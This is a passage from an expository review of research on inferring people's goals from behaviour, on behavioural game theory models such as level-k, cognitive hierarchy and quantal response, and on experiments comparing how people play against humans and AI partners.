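To choose among these accounts, a machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as a mistake. It cannot get these beliefs from observation alone. One example is that programmers do not want to wipe their own databases. Another is noisy rationality, the assumption that what a person does most often is what she most wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no collection of facts about what is can establish what ought to be.

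Observing more behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because Theorem 1 applies to the longer record too. Even if the programmer restores her files after every disaster, that doesn't prove she didn't want to lose them, because a greedy account can give restoring files a reward of 1, like everything else she does. Asking her has the same limitation, because her answer is one more action to explain. We believe her when she says she clicked by accident because we assume that people usually report their mistakes honestly.

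Examining how a person makes decisions might in principle help reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. A printout of her decision procedure could distinguish these explanations, but only for a reader who knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. Working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

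People often agree when they guess one another's goals, so they must share many normative assumptions, though not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They cite another in which participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who relies on common sense about mistakes therefore has to decide whose common sense to use, and whether to use their views from before or after they hear such arguments.

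### When the human model is slightly wrong

In practice, engineers pick a planner and accept that it is not quite right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much this error distorts the inferred reward function. They set aside the ambiguity described above by assuming that, with the correct planner, exactly one reward function would fit the data best. They measure how far the assumed human model is from the true one by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows the more they differ.

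Their Theorem 2 covers any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed human model and any set of observations. However small an error ε we allow, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within ε of the model in every situation, but whose goals the machine would get badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward would be more than half the largest error possible.

Suppose a person sets a slider between 0 and 1, and her goals favour low settings. Her one quirk is a strong attraction to a very narrow band of settings next to 1. The machine observes one choice, at 1, and infers that she likes high settings. Its model of her is almost perfect, because the band is so narrow that she hardly ever chooses a setting inside it. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice for the same reason. The proof places the person's quirks exactly on the actions that the machine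 happened to observe, and a new sample of her choices would almost certainly look different.

Their Theorem 3 is more encouraging. Let θ* stand for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the machine's estimate of them. Under a condition called *strong log-concavity*,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error here is the average KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with her true goals.

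Under this condition, if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against one number in the reward function, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a positive constant c requires. It therefore can't have two peaks. For example, as someone's liking for chocolate grows, she may become less likely to choose vanilla, but she can't then become more likely to choose it again. When c is large, behaviour responds sharply to goals, so we can infer them well from it.

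With plenty of data, the error in the inferred reward function can be bounded in two steps. The machine picks the reward function that fits best under its model. The true one can fit worse by at most the model error, because nothing fits better on average than a perfect description of her behaviour. The curvature c then limits the distance d between the two, since that distance worsens the fit by at least (c/2) × d². If the model error is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. If c is only 0.02, the same model error allows a typical error of up to 1.

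Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is best if a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up could therefore value the reward at either the low or the high end, and a small error in the model of the person could lead the machine to infer the wrong one.

Researchers simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping, cared too little about later rewards, misjudged an engine's power or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the machine's model of the person. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A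 machine that assumed near-perfect play wrongly inferred where they were trying to land, and its estimates improved as its model of the players came closer to how they actually played.

This is modest evidence about people. The researchers pooled the ten players into one imitation model and treated it as the true human. The machine had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The theorem also limits only the error in the inferred reward function, and Hong and colleagues point out that a small error can still lead to a large loss in an unfavourable environment.

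### When the human model is badly wrong

The assumption that people are noisily rational is often much too far from the truth for Theorem 3 to be useful. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and had a machine infer their goals. When the machine treated a short-sighted person as noisily rational, its estimate of her goals could end up worse than its initial guess, made before it observed her behaviour. Suppose she walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A machine that assumes she weighed both will infer that the distant reward can't be much larger.

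When the machine had the right model of a person, it could learn more from short-sighted behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the same two cars, whatever their goals, so the machine learned almost nothing about those goals. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and those who valued it most swerved off the road to overtake. Watching these drivers gave the machine about half the information it needed to identify the reward function. Chan and colleagues found that all but one of the biases they tried could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did.

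In many cases, a machine that knew only the kind of bias a person had, and not its exact strength, did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So even rough findings from psychology could be valuable. But these results come from simulations because, as Chan and colleagues explain, nobody has direct access to a real participant's reward function. Researchers who inferred it from behaviour would be relying on the same kind of assumption they wanted to test.

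A machine can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst simulated cases, the robot moved towards the opposite of the person's goals. Some mistakes about the options did no harm on average, because they helped in some cases as much as they hurt in others.

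### What data can and cannot improve

Armstrong and Mindermann show that if any planner is allowed, no amount of behaviour narrows down a person's goals. Hong and colleagues start from a planner that is nearly right and find that better data and better human models both improve the inference. These results are compatible, but Hong and colleagues leave open how anyone would know that a planner is nearly right.

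The model error in Theorem 3 compares what a person does with what the model predicts for someone who has her true goals, so nobody can calculate it without knowing those goals. Checking the model's predictions against her behaviour doesn't measure this error, because a model can predict every action and still attribute the wrong goals to her. The greedy account of the programmer, for example, correctly predicts every click but gets her goals wrong.

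Data can therefore improve a model of a person only after someone assumes something about her goals or the errors she makes. If a psychologist pays people for correct answers and assumes that they want the money, every wrong answer is evidence about how they turn goals into actions. An engineer who assumes a particular kind of error can instead treat every choice as evidence about the person's goals. Several newer methods rely on one of these two kinds of assumption.

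### Learning from tasks with known goals

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples from many tasks whose rewards are known. Nobody has to specify a planner. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations only reached towards the target and never picked anything up. A system trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

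The method also worked with demonstrations that consistently aimed at the wrong place, as long as the error followed a pattern the network could learn to reverse. It used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. On a version of the pick-up task with misleading demonstrations, cutting the number of training tasks to 80 reduced the distance closed from 78% to 50%.

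Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method infers goals as well as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that behaviour relates to goals in the same way during training and later use. This was true by design in their experiments, where computer programs produced all the behaviour, but it is a substantial assumption for real people. Someone who moves blocks for pay in a laboratory may make different mistakes when pursuing her own goals at home, or once she has adapted to the machine.

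### Estimating attention

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) takes the goals as given and infers part of the planner. It models a driver who plans around only some of the objects on the road, usually those that matter most to her route. Habit also affects what she notices, so someone who learned to drive in southern California might overlook ice. The method estimates how strong these habits are from the way she drives.

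The researchers also applied standard inverse reinforcement learning to a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They let it explain her behaviour by random noise, impatience and a liking for certain icy patches. The driver crossed two patches about equally often, but the best-fitting explanation predicted that she would mostly cross only one of them and sometimes never reach her destination. The wrong human model got her behaviour wrong as well as her goals, so observation could expose the error. Theorem 1 guarantees that some planner will fit any reward function, though not necessarily the one an engineer prefers.

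The attention method recovered habits concerning ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving revealed little about those habits. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, the method needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate a driver's habits. All the drivers whose habits it estimated were simulated. The method assumes that researchers already know the drivers' goals and have listed every relevant habit, and that a driver decides what to notice at the start of a trip and never changes her mind.

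### Inferring the goals of a learner

A person's goals are also harder to infer when she is still learning what she likes, because her early choices may not reflect her settled preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what a machine can infer about such a person under two assumptions.

The weaker assumption is that she is a *no-regret* learner, which means that her average loss from not having made the best choice all along shrinks towards zero. The machine can then infer which option she prefers, but it may never be able to infer how much she prefers it. Suppose someone watches only thrillers. She may like them far more than anything else, or she may like every genre equally and so have no reason to switch. Her choices are the same in both cases, and she has no regret in either. If the thrillers ran out, the machine could not infer from those choices whether she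 would mind, or whether to offer her a comedy or a documentary.

The stronger assumption is that her choices settle into noisy rationality. She still picks worse options occasionally, and how often she picks each one reveals how much worse it is. The paper proves that if she learns quickly enough, estimates based on these frequencies approach her true values, apart from a constant added to all of them. But the machine needs the value of β to make these estimates, because the same frequencies imply a different gap between two films' values for each β, no matter how many of her choices it observes.

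## How well do theories predict people's choices in strategic games?

In a laboratory game, researchers set the payoff for every outcome and tell the players. If the players want the money, their choices show how they reason about one another. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments for decades, in a field called *behavioural game theory*. People depart from the equilibrium prediction in two well-known games: they turn down money in the ultimatum game, and most of them stop reasoning after a step or two in a number-guessing game.

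### The ultimatum game

Any split can be a Nash equilibrium in the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. If a responder plans to reject anything below 40 out of 100, the proposer's best response is to offer 40, and the responder then loses nothing by having that plan. Game theorists usually rule out such equilibria because a responder who cares only about money would accept an offer of 10 despite the plan. That leaves the textbook prediction, in which the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the responder accepts it.

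*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. When the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected less often.

A proposer who offers 40% may be generous, or she may be selfish and afraid of rejection. Researchers can separate these motives with the *dictator game*, in which the other player cannot reject the offer. In *Actions and Beliefs*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2005) combined data from both games, using a large representative sample of the Dutch population, and also asked people how likely they thought various choices were. A model that used these stated expectations predicted behaviour better than one that assumed proposers' expectations were correct. So a model of a proposer should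 include her beliefs as well as her goals, without assuming that those beliefs are accurate.

Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, argued from four experiments that self-interest is still very much present in both proposers and responders. This is consistent with offers of 40%, because a selfish proposer who expects people to reject low offers has good reason to make higher ones.

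### A machine that makes offers

Suppose a machine proposes how to split 100 with a person and wants to keep as much as it can. If it offers x, its average earnings are

(100 − x) × (probability that the person accepts x)

The table shows this calculation for two sets of acceptance rates. The measured rates come from *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia*, a study of about 90 people. The illustrative rates are invented and describe people who are somewhat more willing to accept a mid-sized offer.

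| Offer | Measured acceptance rate | Machine's average earnings | Illustrative acceptance rate | Machine's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 24.6 | 20% | 18.0 |
| 20 | 38% | 30.6 | 45% | 36.0 |
| 30 | 58% | 40.8 | 75% | 52.5 |
| 40 | 81% | 48.8 | 93% | 55.8 |
| 50 | 99% | 49.4 | 99% | 49.5 |

A machine that used the textbook prediction would offer 10, on the assumption that it would keep 90. At the illustrative acceptance rates, that offer would earn 18 on average, while an offer of 40 would earn 55.8. An offer of 10 would earn as much only if 62% of people accepted it.

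The textbook offer is the worst in the table under either set of rates, so a designer can reject it without knowing which set is right. The best offer is 50 under the measured rates and 40 under the illustrative ones. A machine that offers 40 when 50 is best gives up less than 1 on average, compared with more than 6 if it offers 50 when 40 is best. A designer with only these two guesses to go on could reasonably choose 40.

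The measured rates average over rounds in which the participant had contributed more than the opponent, less, or the same, so they are not a general norm. People accepted 69% of all offers when the opponent had contributed more and 52% when the contributions were equal, so their view of a fair share depended on how much each player had contributed.

Acceptance rates also change with experience. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against different strangers. Responders became more likely to accept high offers and to reject low ones. They were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger. If people treat a machine the same way, a generous opening offer could make them less willing to accept an ordinary one later.

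### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, also called the *beauty contest*, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If everyone chose some higher number, any player could do better by going lower.

A player might instead begin by supposing that the others choose at random, so that their average is 50. Her best guess is then about two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. If she expects everyone else to have thought of that, she should guess 22.2, and if she expects them to have thought of that too, 14.8. After k steps of this reasoning, her guess is

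50 × (2/3)^k

and the sequence runs 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9 and so on towards 0. (The small effect of her own guess on the average makes her true best guess slightly lower.)

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom, for a prize of about $13 a round. When the target was two-thirds of the average, the average first guess was 36.7. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium. Almost half of the players chose numbers close to 33 or 22, and few chose much lower numbers. The winning number was about 25, so a player who chose the equilibrium would have lost to someone who expected the others to reason only one step.

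Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. By the last round, the median guess in the four groups had fallen to between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that players had become more sophisticated. They now started from the previous round's average instead of from 50, and the most common choice was still about two steps below the starting point. Guesses fell because the average kept falling. Nagel thought a simpler rule explained the changes better. People who had cut too little from the last average cut more the next time, and people who had cut too much cut less. About 73% of the adjustments fitted that rule.

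Experience brought players closer to equilibrium in the guessing game, but it moved responders in the ultimatum game further away, because they became more likely to reject low offers. A designer who expects people to play many rounds therefore cannot assume that practice will make the equilibrium prediction accurate.

### Models of limited reasoning and noise

*Level-k reasoning* extends the pattern in the guessing game to other games. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, usually at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. The theory does not specify what share of people reason at each level, so researchers estimate this from data. They also have to assume how level-0 players choose.

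A level-2 player in this theory believes that everyone else is at level 1, although some of them may be at level 0. The *cognitive hierarchy* model, from Camerer, Ho and Chong, replaces that belief with a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of the population at level h follows a Poisson distribution:

f(h) = e^(−τ) × τ^h / h!

A level-k player has the proportions of the lower levels right but does not imagine that anyone thinks as far as she does. Her probability that an opponent is at level h, for any h below k, is

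f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

Researchers have to estimate only τ (tau), the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of people are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player then believes that 40% of her opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing game she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k theory.

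Both models assume that people above level 0 carry out their best responses perfectly. *Quantal response* models drop that assumption and apply noisy rationality to games. With two options,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The value of each option now depends on what the other player is likely to do. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player has correct expectations about the other's choices, including the noise in them. Researchers estimate β, and as it grows, the prediction approaches a Nash equilibrium.

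The game of Chicken shows what difference the noise makes. If the other driver drives on with probability q, driving on is worth 1 − 11q and swerving is worth −q, a difference of 1 − 10q. In the Nash equilibrium where both drivers randomize, q is 10% and they crash in one meeting out of 100. In the quantal response equilibrium where both behave alike, q has to satisfy

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (1 − 10q)))

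With β = 1, the solution is about 22%, and the drivers crash in about one meeting out of 20. A crash rate estimated from the Nash equilibrium would be wrong by a factor of five, even though the drivers understand each other perfectly and are only a little careless.

Researchers often combine these ideas. In a level-k quantal response model, players reason a limited number of steps and respond noisily at each step. Some versions add risk aversion or allow players to misjudge how noisily their opponents respond.

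### Telling a poor theory from noise

A theory that mispredicts half of all choices may be bad, or the choices may be nearly impossible to predict. Two people who face the same game often choose differently, so a predictor that knows only the game has to be wrong about one of them. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a way to separate the two explanations. They define a theory's *completeness* as

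(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. A theory with 0% completeness predicts no better than that rule, and one with 100% completeness predicts as well as anything could using the same information.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. For each game, the table records the action that most people chose in one part of the data and predicts that action for the rest. It uses no theory, but with enough players per game its predictions are close to the best possible. They evaluated the cognitive hierarchy model this way, using 23,137 first-time choices in 486 games with three actions for each player.

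| Games | Random guessing: wrong | Cognitive hierarchy: wrong | Lookup table: wrong | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 66% | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| The largest joint payoff needs actions that level-k players avoid | 66% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| One action is far better against a random opponent | 66% | 28% | 27% | 97% |

The model made fewer mistakes in the second group of games than in the first, but only because people were more predictable there. It captured about two-thirds of the predictable variation in both groups. In the third group it was wrong more than a quarter of the time, but it could hardly have done better.

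The higher levels of the hierarchy contributed little to the model's success. In every game, the action the model predicted would be most common was the level-1 action, which has the best average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. A designer could have made the same predictions by averaging each row of the payoff table and picking the row with the highest average.

The lowest achievable error depends on what information the predictor has. With data on how a player chose in earlier games, it might predict some of the choices that look random from the payoffs alone. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes that once a theory is close to the limit, inventing new formulas with the same inputs is futile, and researchers should look for new things to measure. Completeness also depends on which games the researchers chose, as the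 table shows.

A high completeness score means less if the theory could have fitted any data. The degenerate accounts of the programmer in the previous section, for example, would fit whatever she did. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside *restrictiveness*, a measure of how much the theory rules out. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes the test, in which researchers generate artificial data sets and check how closely the theory can fit them.

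Completeness also scores a theory at its best-fitting parameter values, which someone with no data would not know. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes an alternative that averages a theory's performance over its possible parameter values, weighted by plausibility. This average better reflects the situation of an engineer who has picked a theory of human behaviour from a textbook and never tested it on users.

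### Testing the theories on thousands of games

Most experiments in this field used a few games that researchers had picked for some special feature. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, had a computer generate 2,416 games, 17 times as many as the largest earlier collection. Each player had two options, and payoffs were whole numbers of points from 1 to 50. The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 4,673 finished. Each played 20 games, with a new anonymous opponent every time and no results until the end, for a total of 93,460 decisions.

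One of the games shows how the theories differ. A player who chooses A gets 17 points if her opponent chooses C and 30 if the opponent chooses D. If she chooses B, she gets 34 against C and 15 against D. Against an opponent who picks at random, A averages 23.5 points and B averages 24.5, so a noisy level-1 player is close to indifferent. But the opponent never does worse with C than with D. A player who notices this expects C, so she expects 34 points from B and only 17 from A.

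The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the eight payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each option. They then scored each theory's completeness on a scale where random guessing is 0% and the network is 100%.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, noise, risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, noise, beliefs about the opponent's noise, risk aversion | 86% |
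| As above, but a network sets both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
| A network also sets the mix of reasoning levels for each game | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 100% |

Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives Nash equilibrium a score of 24%, which, if anything, overstates its accuracy. According to the preprint, the score measures only how well the predictions track differences between games. By average squared error, the equilibrium predictions did worse than a constant guess of 50% (0.1625 against 0.0875). They often have everyone choosing the same option, which increases the error when people's choices are split. If 70% of people choose A, for example, predicting 100% gives a squared error of 0.09, while predicting 50% gives 0.04.

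The simplest behavioural model in the table closes most of the gap left by equilibrium, with only two numbers to estimate, one for noise and one for risk aversion. A designer who cannot run a large study could still improve greatly on equilibrium by fitting those two numbers to a modest amount of data. Recovering most of the remaining 18 percentage points takes far more data, because the models that do so need a network trained on thousands of games.

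A network is a less certain benchmark than a lookup table because it can miss predictable patterns in people's choices. This network probably missed little. Its average squared error was 0.0073, and even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would have had an error of roughly 0.004. Only about 39 people played each game, so the observed choice rates differed from the true probabilities by chance.

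In the preprint, two models that assume different kinds of reasoning predicted people's choices equally well, so the scores don't show how people think. A model with two steps of reasoning scored 86%, and so did a quantal response equilibrium with the same additions. Players in the first model stop reasoning after two steps, while players in the second have mutually consistent expectations about each other. Either model can be used to forecast choices in similar games, but the scores don't show which one to use for predicting how people would respond to an opponent that reasons differently.

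### What makes a game hard

The older theories use the same parameter values in every game. Zhu and colleagues suspected that this was the theories' main weakness, and built hybrid models to test this. In a hybrid, a network takes a game's payoffs as input and sets the noise parameter for that game. The ordinary quantal response formula then predicts choices from the parameter and the payoffs. Unlike the network that predicts choices directly, a hybrid keeps quantities with a known meaning, so researchers can see what it has learned about people.

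In the hybrid that scored 96%, everyone reasons for two steps, and only the noise in their choices varies from game to game. Letting the number of steps vary as well raised the score by one percentage point. Variation in the noise in people's own choices mattered more than variation in how noisy they thought their opponents were. This suggests that games differ mainly in how reliably people find their own best response.

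To find out which games produce the most noise, the researchers related the fitted noise parameter to a list of features that anyone can calculate from the payoffs. People chose more reliably when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. They chose less reliably when:

- finding a stable choice took more steps of reasoning
- the payoffs varied more
- the player's own highest payoff was further above the opponent's
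- the options differed in ways that largely cancelled out

The game with A and B has the last feature. B is 17 points better than A if the opponent chooses C and 15 points worse if the opponent chooses D, but only 1 point better on average.

Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants, who also reported how sure they were of each choice. People took longer over games that scored as more complex and were less sure of their answers, but the relationships were weak (correlations of 0.23 and 0.24). In the preprint, the features account for only about a third of the variation in the fitted noise. Some of that third may reflect the size of the payoffs more than the difficulty of the game. The formula treats a 5-point advantage the same whether the payoffs are near 5 or near 50. If people care less about 5 points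 when the sums are large, the fitted noise will rise even in an easy game.

The hybrid models still predicted choices well in the follow-up. In the preprint, the model with two steps and fixed noise explained 81% of the variation between the new games, and the version with game-specific noise explained 89%, compared with 26% for Nash equilibrium.

A machine could use these results to judge when to trust its forecasts of people. Most people will probably choose the option that leads to the best outcome for both players, if the game has one. If the options have large differences that nearly cancel out, the machine should expect people to choose differently from one another, and avoid plans that fail when a person picks the worse option.

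### Beyond first-round play

The participants in the large experiment never learned the outcomes of their earlier games, so the results describe how people play an unfamiliar game. Nagel's players changed their guesses within four rounds. Someone who uses the same AI system every day gets far more feedback than that, so a noise parameter estimated from first attempts could soon be out of date.

The games were also unusually clear, with every outcome listed as a number in four cells on a screen. Zhu and colleagues point out that in real life the outcomes, the options and the opponent's intentions can all be ambiguous. The researchers also left out every game without an equilibrium in which both players make a definite choice, such as the one between the bank's guard and the thief, where each side has to be unpredictable.

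The stakes were tiny. A point was worth one cent, and only one of a participant's 20 games counted towards the bonus. Choosing B over A in the example, against an opponent who picks C, was worth less than a cent on average. Some of the noise may come from people who did not think the problem was worth the effort. The ultimatum results suggest that larger sums change behaviour, but not how much a larger bonus would have reduced the noise here.

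The models predict what share of people will choose an option, while an AI system usually deals with one person at a time. If 70% of people choose A, each person might choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always choose A while the rest never do. A system that interacts with someone only once can ignore the difference, but one that interacts with her every day would benefit from learning how she chooses. Zhu and colleagues studied differences between games, not differences between players.

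Finally, the opponents were people, and each theory assumes something about what players expect of one another. The guess of 33 makes sense to someone who imagines a room full of people choosing at random. It is less obvious what that person should expect from a machine, so the levels of reasoning and noise that researchers have measured in games between people may not apply when a person plays against one.

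## Do people play differently when the other player is a machine?

An engineer can safely reuse data from games between people only if people treat a machine like a human player. People might treat it differently for three main reasons. A person may expect a machine to reason better or worse than a human would. She may expect it to be more or less willing to cooperate. Or she may care less about how much it earns.

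A player's false beliefs about a machine's skill or cooperativeness should fade as she watches it play. If she doesn't care how much it earns, that may not change, because nothing the machine does would prove her wrong. She may also have no special attitude to machines, and respond to one that plays differently from most people just as she would to a person who played that way. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to make the machine play like a person or change only what participants believe about their partner.

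### Experiments before ChatGPT

Crandall and colleagues (2018) gave a game-playing algorithm a set of pre-programmed messages. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that these messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation and brought it close to the rate between two people.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) paired participants with a person or a bot in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, report that the bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. Yasseri and colleagues also cite March's 2021 review of experiments with computer players as evidence that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation.

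### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 university students play the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three. The winner got £3, split equally if players tied. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices in both settings. Nobody saw any results until the end.

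The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7 points on average. Much of the difference came from guesses of zero, the equilibrium, which three students chose against people and eleven chose against the models.

The 12 students the researchers classed as good at strategic reasoning chose zero more often than the rest, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. All 12 had worked out that zero cannot lose in a two-player version of the game, responded well when they could see the other players' numbers, and acted consistently with their own predictions. They were a sixth of the sample but made four of the eleven zero choices (six, by another count in the paper).

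The researchers asked students to explain their choices against the models. Six of the eleven who chose zero thought the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. This expectation is surprising because the prize was fixed at £3, and sharing it would not increase the total.

In fact, both models chose 50. Against two players who choose 50, any lower number wins the whole prize, so the students' mistake cost them nothing. The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, are now long out of date, and people's expectations may have changed since the experiment in April 2024.

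The drop in the average guess is weak evidence because the students always played against people first. They may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. Without the 18 students whose session began with the human version, the drop shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant. Among the other 54 students, the number of zeros still rises from three to nine, but that difference is also just short of significance. The instructions also described the models as "advanced", which may have suggested that they would play well.

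People adjust to human opponents in a similar way. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. An engineer may therefore be able to keep a theory such as level-k reasoning and change only its assumptions about what people expect of their opponents.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

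In the guessing game, a player's choice depends on what she expects the others to do. In the trust game, the second player doesn't need to predict what her partner will do. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. When she chooses, she already knows that her partner has cooperated, and her partner has no further moves. If she treats a machine worse than a person, it must be because she cares less about its earnings or feels less obliged to return its trust.

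*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The researchers had first published the US results in 2021. Each participant played one game once, with either another person or an AI. The researchers made the AI cooperate as often as people had in the same role.

| Share who cooperated | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
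|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Americans trusted the AI about as readily as they trusted a person, but they were less than half as likely to return its trust than a person's. Those who had exploited a cooperative AI reported little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

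The drop among second players in Japan, from 66% to 56%, was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real drop. The difference between the two countries was significant. A model based on how people treat each other would not have predicted it, because people cooperated with each other about as much in both countries. The Japanese data are from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes there may have changed too.

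### When a person receives the machine's winnings

Machines often act for somebody, as when a bot negotiates for a seller. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied this situation in an online experiment with five games and 2,905 participants. ChatGPT made some decisions for a participant, who kept the earnings. When participants knew that ChatGPT had decided for their partner, they were less generous or less cooperative in all five games.

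Two of the games help to separate the causes. In one, both players picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one. Their payoffs were always equal, so even a selfish player would have tried to match her partner. With a human partner, 69% picked the most popular planet, compared with 60% when ChatGPT was choosing. This is most likely because people were less sure what ChatGPT would pick. Their doubt was justified, since ChatGPT rarely picked the popular planet.

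The other was a trust game in which the second player decided how much of 6 units to return if the first player trusted her. Participants returned 2.55 units on average when a person had made the decision to trust and 2.35 when ChatGPT had. They were responding to trust in both cases, so beliefs about whether the first player would cooperate cannot explain the difference.

That is a drop of about 8%, far smaller than the drop of more than half in the American trust game. Perhaps people don't mind taking points from a machine but do mind taking money from the person behind it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differed in their instructions, participants and the choices they offered.

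Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 56% with a human partner to 49% with ChatGPT. Concern for the partner and expectations about how it will play can both affect cooperation in that game. In a questionnaire, participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for someone else. They were wrong about ChatGPT's play in at least the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it always cooperated.

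In the ultimatum game, people demanded about as much from ChatGPT as from a person. The lowest offer they would accept, out of 10, averaged 4.17 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person. An engineer whose machine makes offers on someone's behalf could therefore use acceptance rates from games between people as a first estimate of how often people will accept its offers. But participants offered less to ChatGPT (4.53) than to a person (4.81).

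### Repeated games and conversation

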